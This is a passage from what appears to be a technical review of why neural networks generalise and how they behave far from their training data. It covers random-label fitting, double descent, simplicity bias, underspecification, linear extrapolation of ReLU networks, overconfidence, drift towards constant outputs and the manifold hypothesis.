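Slightly wrong features can fit the training data better than the correct ones and still do much worse outside it. In a test with several periodic inputs, Aguilar and colleagues used sines and cosines whose frequency was 10% too low. Inside the training window, these features had an average error of 0.004, compared with 0.008 for features with the correct frequency. Outside the window, their error was about 30 times that of the correct features.

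In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes a representation with the same structure as the process that generated the data. One of their examples is a radial chirp, a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. A model that had recovered the exact rule could determine the answers to 56.3% of distant queries from the training data alone, while ensembles of networks were confidently wrong about the same queries. Their claim is plausible for exact answers, but many uses need only approximate ones, and the materials models described earlier often made good predictions of the energies of compounds containing an unfamiliar element without any exact law. The exact rule's answers are also certain only if someone has chosen the right family of rules, which the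 training data cannot confirm.

### Networks can fit random labels

A network's architecture could settle the choice among functions that fit the training data if it could represent only reasonable ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that standard architectures are far too flexible for that. They trained a small version of the image classifier Inception on CIFAR-10. With the true labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on test images. When they replaced every training label with a random one and kept the same settings, the network again reached 100% on the training images, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Training took only slightly longer. A larger Inception reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels for more than a million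 ImageNet images, and the CIFAR-10 networks could also fit images of pure noise.

Standard measures to prevent overfitting, such as penalising large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of the images, do not explain the good result with true labels. Adding both raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The experiment also undermined a classical explanation of generalisation based on the capacity of a class of models, which is roughly its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the theory guarantees training error will be close to the error on new draws when capacity is small relative to the number of examples. The theory gives no useful guarantee for a class that can fit random labels.

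Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for any n distinct points in d dimensions. Suppose we add 10,000 off-distribution images, of house numbers, to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and label the house numbers however we like. Some network with about 123,000 weights fits all 60,000 images. So even among networks of one fixed form, a perfect fit to the training data does not constrain how the network labels the house numbers. The theorem shows only that such networks exist, not which one training finds.

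### When more parameters reduce the error

As a model gains parameters, its test error often falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The error typically peaks when the model has barely enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. Larger models can therefore generalise well even with zero training error, although textbooks used to warn that such models usually generalise poorly. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces double descent back to at least 1989, three decades before it became a famous puzzle about neural networks, and reproduces it with an image classifier and a linear model.

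In the linear case, a model with as many parameters as examples usually has only one exact fit, which must reproduce the noise in the data even if that requires huge weights. With more parameters, infinitely many exact fits exist, and gradient descent finds the one with the smallest weights, as it did for the polynomial through five points. Adding parameters widens the set of exact fits and spreads the signal over more weights, so the one with the smallest weights can become less erratic.

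Double descent describes error on new draws from the training distribution, so the second fall in that error is not evidence about error on other inputs. The polynomial with the smallest weights also fitted its five points exactly, yet it had a large error at x = 3.

### A preference for simple functions

Small weights are one kind of simplicity. Another is how briefly one can describe a function's outputs. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, took a small ReLU network with seven binary inputs and set its weights at random, without any training. A function of seven binary digits is a table of 128 outputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. The ones that came up most often all had highly compressible tables. The probability of a function f falls off roughly as

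```
P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f))
```

where K(f) is the length in bits of a compressed description of its table. The number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two effects nearly cancel. A random network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity, while a function picked at random from all 2¹²⁸ is almost certain to be complex.

That does not show that the preference for simple functions causes good generalisation. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tested this with networks whose preference could be weakened by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. Each network was trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the other 64. Networks with the strong preference made far fewer errors than networks with the weak one when the true function was simple, but both did badly when it was complex.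 A method with no preference among the 2⁶⁴ exact fits did no better than chance. Even the weakened networks favoured the simplest functions over the average one by a factor of about 10²⁵, but this was too little to offset the vast number of complex functions. Drawing the starting weights from a wider range also led to worse test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Networks can share a preference for simple functions and still learn different ones. Mingard and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 random starts, and the networks reached many different functions that all fit the same 64 examples. In other settings, a shared preference can produce close agreement, such as when separately trained image generators make nearly the same new pictures.

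The binary experiment covers all possible inputs, so the preference for simple functions applies to every entry in the table. No experiment can cover all possible images. Mingard and colleagues estimated the complexity of MNIST networks from their behaviour around 1,000 digits, and their test digits came from the same collection. A function can be simple on those digits and complicated on other images.

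A preference for simple functions can also lead networks to the wrong one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features that work only in the training context. In the earlier example of dogs on grass, "green background" is a simpler rule than any description of a dog, which may be why all the networks would rely on it.

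Which function counts as simpler depends on how we describe it. Dakhmouche and Gorji measure simplicity by the differential equation that a function satisfies. The sine satisfies y″ = −y, while the degree-nine polynomial needs an equation with higher derivatives, such as y⁽¹⁰⁾ = 0, so the sine is simpler by this measure. If we count powers of x instead, the polynomial is simpler, because it needs only five while the sine needs infinitely many.

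### Is any of this special to neural networks?

Wilson argues that neural networks are not the only models that can fit pure noise and still generalise well from structured data. His simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150, with larger penalties on the coefficients of higher powers of x. When the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is nearly straight. The

 polynomial uses higher powers for more complicated data, and it can even fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a statistical method much older than modern deep learning, reproduces the results of Zhang and colleagues' experiments with partly random labels. Both models are very flexible but favour some functions over others, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias.

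The five points on y = x show how much the strength of such a preference matters outside the data. We can fit them exactly with a polynomial of degree five, choosing the fit that minimises the sum of γ^j·w_j², where w_j is the coefficient of x^j. With γ = 1, the sum weights all the coefficients equally, and we get the earlier curve, whose value at x = 3 is −8.4. The value there is −0.6 with γ = 2 and 2.96 with γ = 10. All three polynomials pass through every point, and between the points they differ by less than 0.35.

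Wilson also argues that theory decades old explains why flexible models generalise. One result, the countable hypothesis bound, assigns each possible function h a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function h then satisfies

```
error on new draws ≤ training error + √( ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) )
```

A function that compresses to a small file can receive a large weight. For example, if a classifier makes no mistakes on 50,000 training images and compresses to 1,000 bytes, the bound limits its error to 24% with 95% confidence. Wilson cites earlier work that limited the error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters to 16.6%.

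Sterkenburg and colleagues seem to disagree. They accept that theorems connect the simplicity of a class of models with generalisation, but argue that no theorem does so for the simplicity of an individual model. The bound suggests how both positions can be right. It works because there are at most 2^k descriptions of k bits, so a function that compresses well belongs to a small class. The coding scheme, fixed in advance, defines that class. The bound would also hold for a scheme that gave short codes to bizarre functions, but then we wouldn't expect a short description to fit real data. If a short description does fit real data well, that is evidence that the scheme suits the problem, at least on the training distribution.

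This dispute matters less off-distribution, because the bound applies only to new draws from the distribution that produced the examples. It gives the same guarantee to two functions that have equally short descriptions and make no training errors, however much they differ on inputs from outside that distribution.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Functions that fit the training data equally well could diverge on other inputs, and several studies found that trained networks do. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary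 test images, but their accuracy varied much more on some artificially degraded images, such as pixelated photographs. Similarly, medical models that were equally good at grading eye scans from familiar cameras differed on scans from a type of camera absent from the training data.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found a more extreme case in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy on ordinary test sentences ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs in which the subject and object swap places, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. These sentences were grammatical and used familiar words,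 but the copies' answers depended heavily on chance differences in training.

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to recognise tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals. They measured performance by the probability that the network gives a random tumour image a higher score than a random normal one. This was about 0.998 for the three training hospitals. At a new hospital, which stained its slides differently, it averaged 0.754, with a standard deviation of 0.059 over five seeds. Converting all the images to a common staining raised the average at the new hospital to 0.984 and removed nearly all of the disagreement between seeds, reducing the standard deviation to 0.001. Standardising the colour channels of each image worked equally well, so the detailed physics of staining was not essential.

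A model can also predict accurately without having learned the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the forces acting on the planets, and searched for formulas that described its outputs. These bore little resemblance to Newton's law of gravity and differed depending on which solar systems were sampled. A model can predict positions along an ellipse without calculating a force, so accurate predictions did not require the law. The experiment tests which new function the model learns most readily from a few examples, and does not directly measure how accurate the original predictions are on unfamiliar orbits.

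### Accuracy on the line

These results might suggest that test accuracy is of little use once the distribution changes. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the opposite for many natural changes, in *Accuracy on the Line*. They tested a wide range of models on both the original data and data from a different source, such as newly collected photographs of the same classes or satellite images from later years. Models with higher accuracy on the original data were also more accurate on the new data, and the relation was close to a straight line after a change of scale. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, write it as

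```
Φ⁻¹(new rate) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(original rate)
```

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function in Proposition 1 and stretches out percentages near 0% and 100%. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.9, for example, a model with 90% accuracy on the original data would have about 74% on the new data, and one with 95% would have about 84%. Mukherjee and colleagues found that a similar relation holds for how often fine-tuned language models show a trained behaviour in one domain and in another.

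Such a line is compatible with underspecification. It describes a trend across models that differ widely in accuracy, while McCoy and colleagues compared models with almost the same accuracy. If the results on new data fall close to the line, models with equal test scores also do about equally well on that data. If they scatter widely around it, we cannot tell from test scores which models will do well. Miller and colleagues reported weak relations for some artificially corrupted images and for a tissue dataset, the same dataset on which results varied so much across Aguilar and colleagues' seeds.

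The original data alone don't determine α and β either. Someone has to measure several models on labelled examples from the new distribution before the line can predict another model's accuracy.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks do not change misleading cues enough to expose models that depend on them. Suppose some classifiers rely more heavily than others on grass to recognise dogs. If most dogs in the original photographs stand on grass, these classifiers may score higher there. In new photographs where cats are usually on the grass, they would score lower, and the line relating the two accuracies would slope downwards. According to the paper, a benchmark that reliably exposes this reliance should not show a strong upward line, yet most of the leading ones do. This doesn't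 make the measured correlations wrong. Test accuracy remains a useful guide to changes like those in the benchmarks, but it is much weaker evidence about a change that reverses a cue the models rely on.

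## What networks output far from their data

Beyond the data, the term r·max(0, x − b) can give a fitted function any slope, but it cannot make the function curve. A ReLU network has finitely many such units, so far enough from the data its output follows a straight line whatever the training examples were, and training determines only the line's slope and intercept.

### Beyond the last breakpoint

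Consider a network with one input and three units:

```
f(x) = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2)
```

One network of three ReLU units equals x² at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and follows straight lines between those points, so it is a reasonable fit to a parabola observed between 0 and 3. The units switch on at x = 0, 1 and 2, and the slope rises to 1, then 3, then 5 as x passes these breakpoints. No more units switch on past x = 2, so the slope stays at 5. The output is 44 at x = 10, where x² is 100, and 494 at x = 100, where x² is 10,000. Below zero, all three units are off and the output is always 0.

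When there are several inputs, we can follow a ray by multiplying the input vector by a growing number t. Each unit in the first layer then receives a linear function of t, so it switches on or off at most once. Each unit in the second layer receives a piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces, so it switches only finitely many times, and the same is true of every later layer. There is therefore a last switch, after which each unit either always passes its input on unchanged or always outputs zero, and the network reduces to a + b·t.

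A ReLU network's straight-line extrapolation is correct if the true function is also straight beyond the training data and its slope can be learned from the data. Rocha and colleagues give the example of |x|, which a ReLU network can continue almost perfectly after training on an interval around zero. A network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but if the training data include only three of them, it will not produce the other forty-seven.

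### How soon the line begins

The argument about the last switch does not tell us where that switch occurs. Xu and colleagues proved a theorem about this for two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss. For any direction v there is a slope β_v such that

```
( f((t + h)·v) − f(t·v) ) / h  →  β_v   as t → ∞
```

The difference from β_v falls below any small number ε once t is of order 1/ε. A rough count makes this rate plausible. Along the ray, a unit computing max(0, w·t + b) switches at t = −b/w. It switches beyond a large distance t only if |w| is less than |b|/t, and the share of randomly drawn weights that small is proportional to 1/t.

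The theorem assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitesimal steps. Its training is then equivalent to kernel regression, a method that predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples. Guo, He and Morel (2026) stress in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* that this equivalence breaks down for networks of finite width, so the theorem needs support from experiments.

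Xu and colleagues trained networks with two or four layers in more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and settings. For each network, they recorded 100 outputs along each of 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the training data, and fitted a straight line to each set. The main text reports R² above 0.99 in every case, but the appendix reports this for over 96% of cases. The outputs covered a distance about ten times the size of the training range, so a bend near the edge would barely lower R². Still, the result shows that the outputs of real, finite-width networks become nearly linear at moderate distances from the training data.

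As expected, the networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions beyond the training range. They could continue the sum of absolute values |x₁| + |x₂| + …, which is linear along every ray from the origin, but only with suitable training settings. In one plotted example, a network with different settings got even |x| wrong outside the range, although the architecture can represent that function.

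### Data in every direction

Networks clearly succeeded at extrapolating linear functions, provided the data covered enough directions. Xu and colleagues proved that if the training distribution includes points in every direction from the origin, a two-layer network in the same idealised regime converges to the correct linear function everywhere as the number of examples grows. In a special case, 2d examples in d dimensions are enough if one lies along each of d perpendicular directions and one lies opposite each.

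An ordinary linear regression needs only half as many, because a line has the same slope on both sides of zero. A ReLU network can have a different slope on each side, as the three-unit network does. When Xu and colleagues restricted some input coordinates to positive values, or held one at 0.1 throughout training, the networks made much larger errors on test points where those coordinates varied freely. They compare this with a photo collection that lacks some combinations of features because camels appear only in deserts.

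The condition is demanding because it guarantees that a network will learn the right function only if the data is unlimited. With limited data, a network can still get a linear function wrong, as one did with the linear relationship between the logarithms in Kepler's third law.

### Other kinds of unit

Replacing the ReLU with another activation function changes how a network's output continues outside the training range. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units and different activation functions on x² between −3 and 3. All fitted the parabola closely in that range and departed from it outside. The ReLU network continued at roughly the slope it had reached at the edge of the range. Sigmoid units level off at both ends, so the sigmoid network's output did too, at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

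The third network used GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU and common in language models. A single GELU unit flattens towards zero on one side and rises on the other, to the right if its input weight is positive and to the left if it is negative. The trained network had 34 units with positive weights and 30 with negative ones, so it rose on both sides, with slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, where the correct value is 40,000. Of fifteen GELU networks of various widths, fourteen rose on both sides.

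Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when their units resemble the target function. Networks of tanh units could continue a tanh function if the training range was wide enough to show it levelling off, but they failed on other targets. With units that square their input, a two-layer network continued a quadratic correctly, but a four-layer network did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Cosine units suited cosine targets but were so hard to train that Xu and colleagues tried them only with one or two input dimensions.

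### Putting the curve into the architecture

A designer can rarely choose the right unit for a whole task, but can sometimes supply the one non-linear step the task needs. Xu and colleagues use this idea to explain why graph neural networks sometimes work on graphs much larger than those they trained on. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. In a graph network, each node repeatedly updates its list of numbers by combining messages from its neighbours, and a small ordinary network computes each message.

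Take the task of finding the shortest route from a starting town. The classical Bellman–Ford algorithm updates the distance to each town u by

```
d_new(u) = min over neighbours v of [ d_old(v) + length of road from v to u ]
```

If two neighbours of u are 3 and 7 km from the start, and their roads to u are 4 and 1 km long, the new distance to u is min(3 + 4, 7 + 1) = 7 km. If the graph network combines messages by taking their minimum, the small network only has to add two numbers, a linear task that it can extend to larger values. Many graph networks add up the messages instead, so the small networks have to imitate the minimum, and an imitation that is good inside the training range may not hold outside it.

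Xu and colleagues trained networks on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes with edge lengths from 1 to 5, and tested them on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes with lengths up to 10. Networks that took the minimum did much better on the larger graphs than those that didn't, but the difference was smaller within the training range. Networks trained on very sparse or very dense graphs had larger errors.

The non-linear step can go into the input instead. For bodies moving under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network a precomputed term for each pair of bodies, containing the mass and the inverse-square dependence on distance. The term added no information, but it made the network's task nearly linear, and predictions for unfamiliar masses and distances improved. As with the circle coordinates for the sine wave, whoever designed the input had to know much of the answer beforehand. Xu and colleagues proved their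 account only for a simple task, finding the largest number of edges at any node in a graph, and offered the general version as a hypothesis.

### Confidence that grows with distance

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. For two classes, the probability of the first is σ(g), where σ is the sigmoid and g is the first logit minus the second. Suppose g grows by 0.5 per unit of distance along a ray. At distance 10, g is 5 and the probability is 99.3%. At distance 20, the probability is 99.995%, although the input is even less like the training data.

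Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens along almost every ray. After the last switch, the logit of each class k is a_k + b_k·t. If class m has the largest slope, its probability is

```
1 / ( 1 + sum over other classes k of e^( (a_k − a_m) + (b_k − b_m)·t ) )
```

Every b_k − b_m is negative, so each term in the sum shrinks to zero and the probability tends to 1. The proof fails if two classes have identical slopes in every direction, but that would be an unlikely coincidence in a trained network. Two classes with different slopes can still tie for the largest slope along particular rays, but a randomly chosen ray has zero probability of being one of them. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only moves the effect farther out. With a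 constant of 10, the gap in the example reaches 5 at distance 100.

The two small networks for "if x then y else z" show that this confidence has little to do with the data. With y = z = 0, the trained network's second unit switches on at x = 1.06, just outside the training range, and the logit then rises by 13.1 per unit of x. The output goes from 0.002 at x = 2 to 0.999 at x = 3. The hand-made network's output also tends to 1 as x grows. If every non-zero number counts as true, the correct output is 0, so for large x both networks give a wrong answer with near certainty.

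Pixel values have a maximum, so an image can be scaled only so far before it stops being a valid image. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to multiply the pixel values of uniform random noise before the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top class, reached 99.9%. Separately, they recorded the average confidence on smoothed noise of ordinary brightness, before and after adjusting its pixels to raise the confidence. CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

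| Training data | Confidence on test images | On smoothed noise | On adjusted noise | Median factor to reach 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% | 1.5 |
| SVHN house numbers | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% | 9.9 |

Confidence stayed above 95% for nearly all of the images when the scaled pixel values were cut back to the legal range. For the house-number network, scaling by a factor of 28.1 pushes about 96% of the pixel values to the maximum, so these images are almost blank white. The effect described by the theorem can therefore occur on inputs that a camera could in principle produce.

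### Keeping the output bounded

Hein and colleagues tried to remove this overconfidence by training on noise. Half of each batch consisted of noise images, adjusted to provoke high confidence, and the loss penalised confidence on them. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on ordinary noise fell to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, with no loss of test accuracy. Its confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but on CIFAR-100 photographs it stayed at 76%. The factor by which inputs had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. The network still used ReLUs, so its outputs still became linear when inputs were scaled far enough.

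Changing the architecture can do more to prevent high confidence far from the data. A probability can approach 1 only if the gap between logits grows without limit. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs and makes its logit a weighted sum of the squares of the last hidden activations. The other logits grow only linearly with those activations, so the extra class's logit eventually exceeds them as inputs move away from the data.

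Many networks already contain layer normalisation, which makes the output level off along a ray instead of continuing to grow. It subtracts the average from a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the activations by 1,000 leaves the result practically unchanged. Batch normalisation, a similar method, does not have this effect, because after training it divides by fixed numbers computed from the training data.

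*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in an infinitely wide network bounds the network's output, averaged over random initial weights, for any training set and at any distance from the training data. Without layer normalisation, the output grows without limit for some training sets. The bound depends on how training chooses the weights, because some weights that fit the data equally well give arbitrarily large outputs even with layer normalisation.

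When small networks were fitted to points from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, the plain ReLU networks typically continued the trend at the edge of the data. Those with layer normalisation soon levelled off, wherever the normalisation was placed, which is wrong for the straight line. A classifier with bounded logits can also be overconfident. If the gap between the logits of a two-class classifier levels off at 5, the probability of the favoured class stays at 99.3% however far the input is from the data.

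### Drift towards a constant

The confidence on smoothed noise in the table was lower than on test images for all four networks. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that this is part of a general pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, the outputs tend to approach the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises the average training loss when the network ignores its input. Its value depends on the loss:

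- With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the frequency of each class in the training labels, or 10% for every class of CIFAR-10.
- With squared error, it is the average label.
- With a Gaussian likelihood loss, where the network outputs a mean and a variance, it is the mean and variance of all the training labels.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered or unfamiliar versions. The test sets included corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, skin lesions photographed in other countries, blurred faces for a network that estimates age, and Amazon reviews by new users. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by how well a simple classifier, using features from a pretrained network, could tell it from the training data. The OOD score is the average probability that the classifier gave to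 the correct source, and it runs from 0.5 to 1. Within each dataset, outputs were generally closer to the optimal constant solution when the score was higher, under all three losses.

With the Gaussian loss, the predicted variance grew on unfamiliar inputs, which fits a drift towards the optimal constant solution but not a simple shrinking of outputs towards zero. The two explanations can't be told apart for a classifier with balanced classes, because equal logits of zero give the optimal constant solution there.

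The evidence has some weak points. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a test set of only one familiar kind of training image would get a high OOD score, though the network might handle it well. For the Amazon reviews, they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, to strengthen the shift. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the outputs towards the constant. This problem doesn't affect the image results.

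### Shrinking signals and remaining biases

Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W, and adds constants called biases. Kang and colleagues measured the size of the product of W and the input in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The product shrank steadily in the later layers as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs. This seems to happen because W responds strongly only to the few directions in which the representations of training images lie, and the representations of unfamiliar images lie partly outside those directions. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

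When the signal from the input fades, the biases determine the output. Suppose a network estimates age as a bias of 35 plus a signal that ranges from −30 to +40 on familiar faces. If a heavy blur reduces the signal to a tenth of its size, the estimates range only from 32 to 39. Kang and colleagues set the signal to zero at a late layer and found that the biases alone produced an output close to the optimal constant solution.

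*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why the biases hold this value. It proves that, under certain symmetry conditions on the data, linear networks with biases first learn to give the average label for every input, and only later learn to tell inputs apart. Image classifiers with non-linear units went through the same phase, as did people learning a similar task over three days. Networks without biases can go through it too if the inputs have enough in common, so biases are not the only possible cause. Later training could overwrite what the biases learned early, so Kang and colleagues' direct measurement is stronger evidence.

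Outputs do not drift towards the constant when an unfamiliar input produces a strong signal. Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits adversarially, changing the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. These images were easy to distinguish from ordinary digits, but the outputs moved further from the constant, and the signals were larger than normal in every layer. In the age network, blur moved the estimates towards the average, while noise of scattered extreme pixels moved them away from it, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

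A designer can use the drift toward the optimal constant solution by choosing a loss for which that solution is a cautious action. In one test, a network earned 1 point for a correct label, lost 4 for a wrong one and scored 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant choice is to abstain. As images became less familiar, networks trained to predict the points for each action abstained more often and outscored ordinary classifiers, which almost never abstained, by a growing margin. An ordinary classifier's probabilities may become nearly equal on strange images, but it still picks the class with the largest one. Tiny differences then decide the label, which could therefore be arbitrary even when the probabilities are predictable.

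### The same network at two scales

The same network can be highly confident on some inputs far from its data and drift towards a constant output on others. Suppose the gap between two logits is 5 for a familiar image, which gives a probability of 99.3%. For an unfamiliar image at ordinary brightness, the weights respond weakly and the gap is only 0.5, so the probability drifts down to 62%. Multiplying the unfamiliar image by ten raises the gap to 5 and the probability to 99.3%. Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs scaled without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues studied natural and artificial changes at ordinary scale, and their theory assumes inputs of limited size.

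Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings differently, noting that softmax probabilities and the activations in networks with normalisation layers are bounded. They restrict their claim about divergence to unnormalised networks that output a plain number. This explains why some outputs stay finite, but not why they approach the optimal constant solution, since a probability of 1 is also finite and is as far from that solution as a classifier can get. Kang and colleagues also saw similar shrinking whether networks used layer normalisation, batch normalisation or neither. The size of the input and how strongly the weights respond to its direction explain more of the shrinking.

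For inputs of ordinary scale, the drift is often far from complete. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 82.5% on smoothed noise, which is lower than its 94.9% on test images but far above the 10% of a uniform guess over ten classes. The adjusted noise, which brought every network to 100% confidence, was also of ordinary brightness. The drift is what usually happens on unfamiliar inputs that were not chosen to fool the network.

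### Larger models and text

For their language model, Kang and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, to classify reviews. If a model instead predicts the next word, the optimal constant solution is the overall frequency of each word in the training text, so a model drifting towards it would spread its probability over common words.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a related but less direct test of small English, Japanese and Classical Chinese language models. The models had higher perplexity on questions about unfamiliar matters, meaning they gave the text lower probability. The researchers also generated 30 answers to each question and counted expressions such as "perhaps" and "not sure". These expressions were not significantly more common on unfamiliar questions in any of the three languages. For example, when a prompt described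 a Han dynasty envoy presenting the art of flight at court, the Classical Chinese model continued that the emperor was greatly pleased.

Higher perplexity could mean that a model's predictions are drifting towards overall word frequencies, but perplexity would also be higher if the model confidently expected the wrong words. Flatter probabilities wouldn't necessarily make the generated text express doubt either. The model would still choose each word based on how people write, and the texts it learned from rarely express doubt at the points where the model lacks information.

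## Manifolds in data and representations, and the directions off them

A network often responds weakly to unfamiliar inputs because its weights respond mainly to the few directions in which its training data vary. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional images, and 216 for 95%. A network's response along the remaining directions depends largely on whether training adjusted its weights there.

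### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold of dimension d is a set that looks like flat d-dimensional space around each of its points, as the Earth's surface looks like a plane to someone standing on it. The manifold hypothesis is that the support of the data distribution is a d-dimensional manifold in D-dimensional space, with d much smaller than D. For example, turning a cup or dimming the lights changes thousands of pixels in a photograph, but a few numbers describe the change. Sensor noise makes the hypothesis strictly false for photographs, so researchers usually say that the data lie on or near a manifold.

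To estimate d, the intrinsic dimension, one can look at how quickly neighbours accumulate around a data point. Doubling the radius of a small ball doubles the number of neighbours on a curve, quadruples it on a sheet and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. In high dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are therefore all at nearly the same distance. The standard estimator uses the distances T₁ to T_k from a point x to its k nearest neighbours:

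```
d(x) = 1 / ( average of ln(T_k / T_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1 )
```

With k = 2, the estimate is 1.4 if the second neighbour is twice as far away as the first, and 10.5 if it is only 10% further away. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) averaged the logarithms over many images before taking the inverse.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimated dimension, k = 3 to k = 20 |
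|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 |
| SVHN house numbers | 3,072 | 9 to 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 |

To check their method of estimating dimension, Pope and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of dogs by varying ten numbers, and the estimates came out around ten. They also trained networks to tell two breeds apart in generated pictures. The networks needed more examples when more numbers varied, but enlarging the pictures made little difference to how many they needed.

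The figures in the table are probably too low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that estimators of this kind underestimate the true dimension by more as it increases. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used a different method, based on a diffusion model (a type of image generator), and estimated about 97 dimensions for MNIST and about 30 after the digits were shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels. All these estimates are far below the number of pixels, but the intrinsic dimension of MNIST is still uncertain by a factor of several.

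### More than one manifold

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that image collections consist of several separate manifolds with different dimensions. One can gradually change any handwritten 2 into any other 2 while keeping it a 2 throughout, but changing a 2 into an 8 means passing through shapes that are neither. An 8 can also vary in more ways than a 1, so its manifold has more dimensions.

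Brown and colleagues tested the separation with generators that turn random noise into images through a continuous function. Such a function cannot split the noise into separate pieces, so a single generator trained on two separate manifolds must also produce some images in the gap between them. They compared one generator for a whole dataset with a set of generators, one per class, that used the same total computation. On a measure of image quality where lower is better, the per-class generators scored 13.5 on MNIST and the single generator scored 19.1. Generators trained on random splits of the digits scored 23.7, so the larger number of weights doesn't explain the improvement.

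Separate generators also helped on CIFAR-10, but on the house-number dataset a random split did about as well as a split by class. On CIFAR-100 the separate generators did much worse, perhaps because each class has few images. The estimated dimension varied widely between classes in every dataset except the house numbers.

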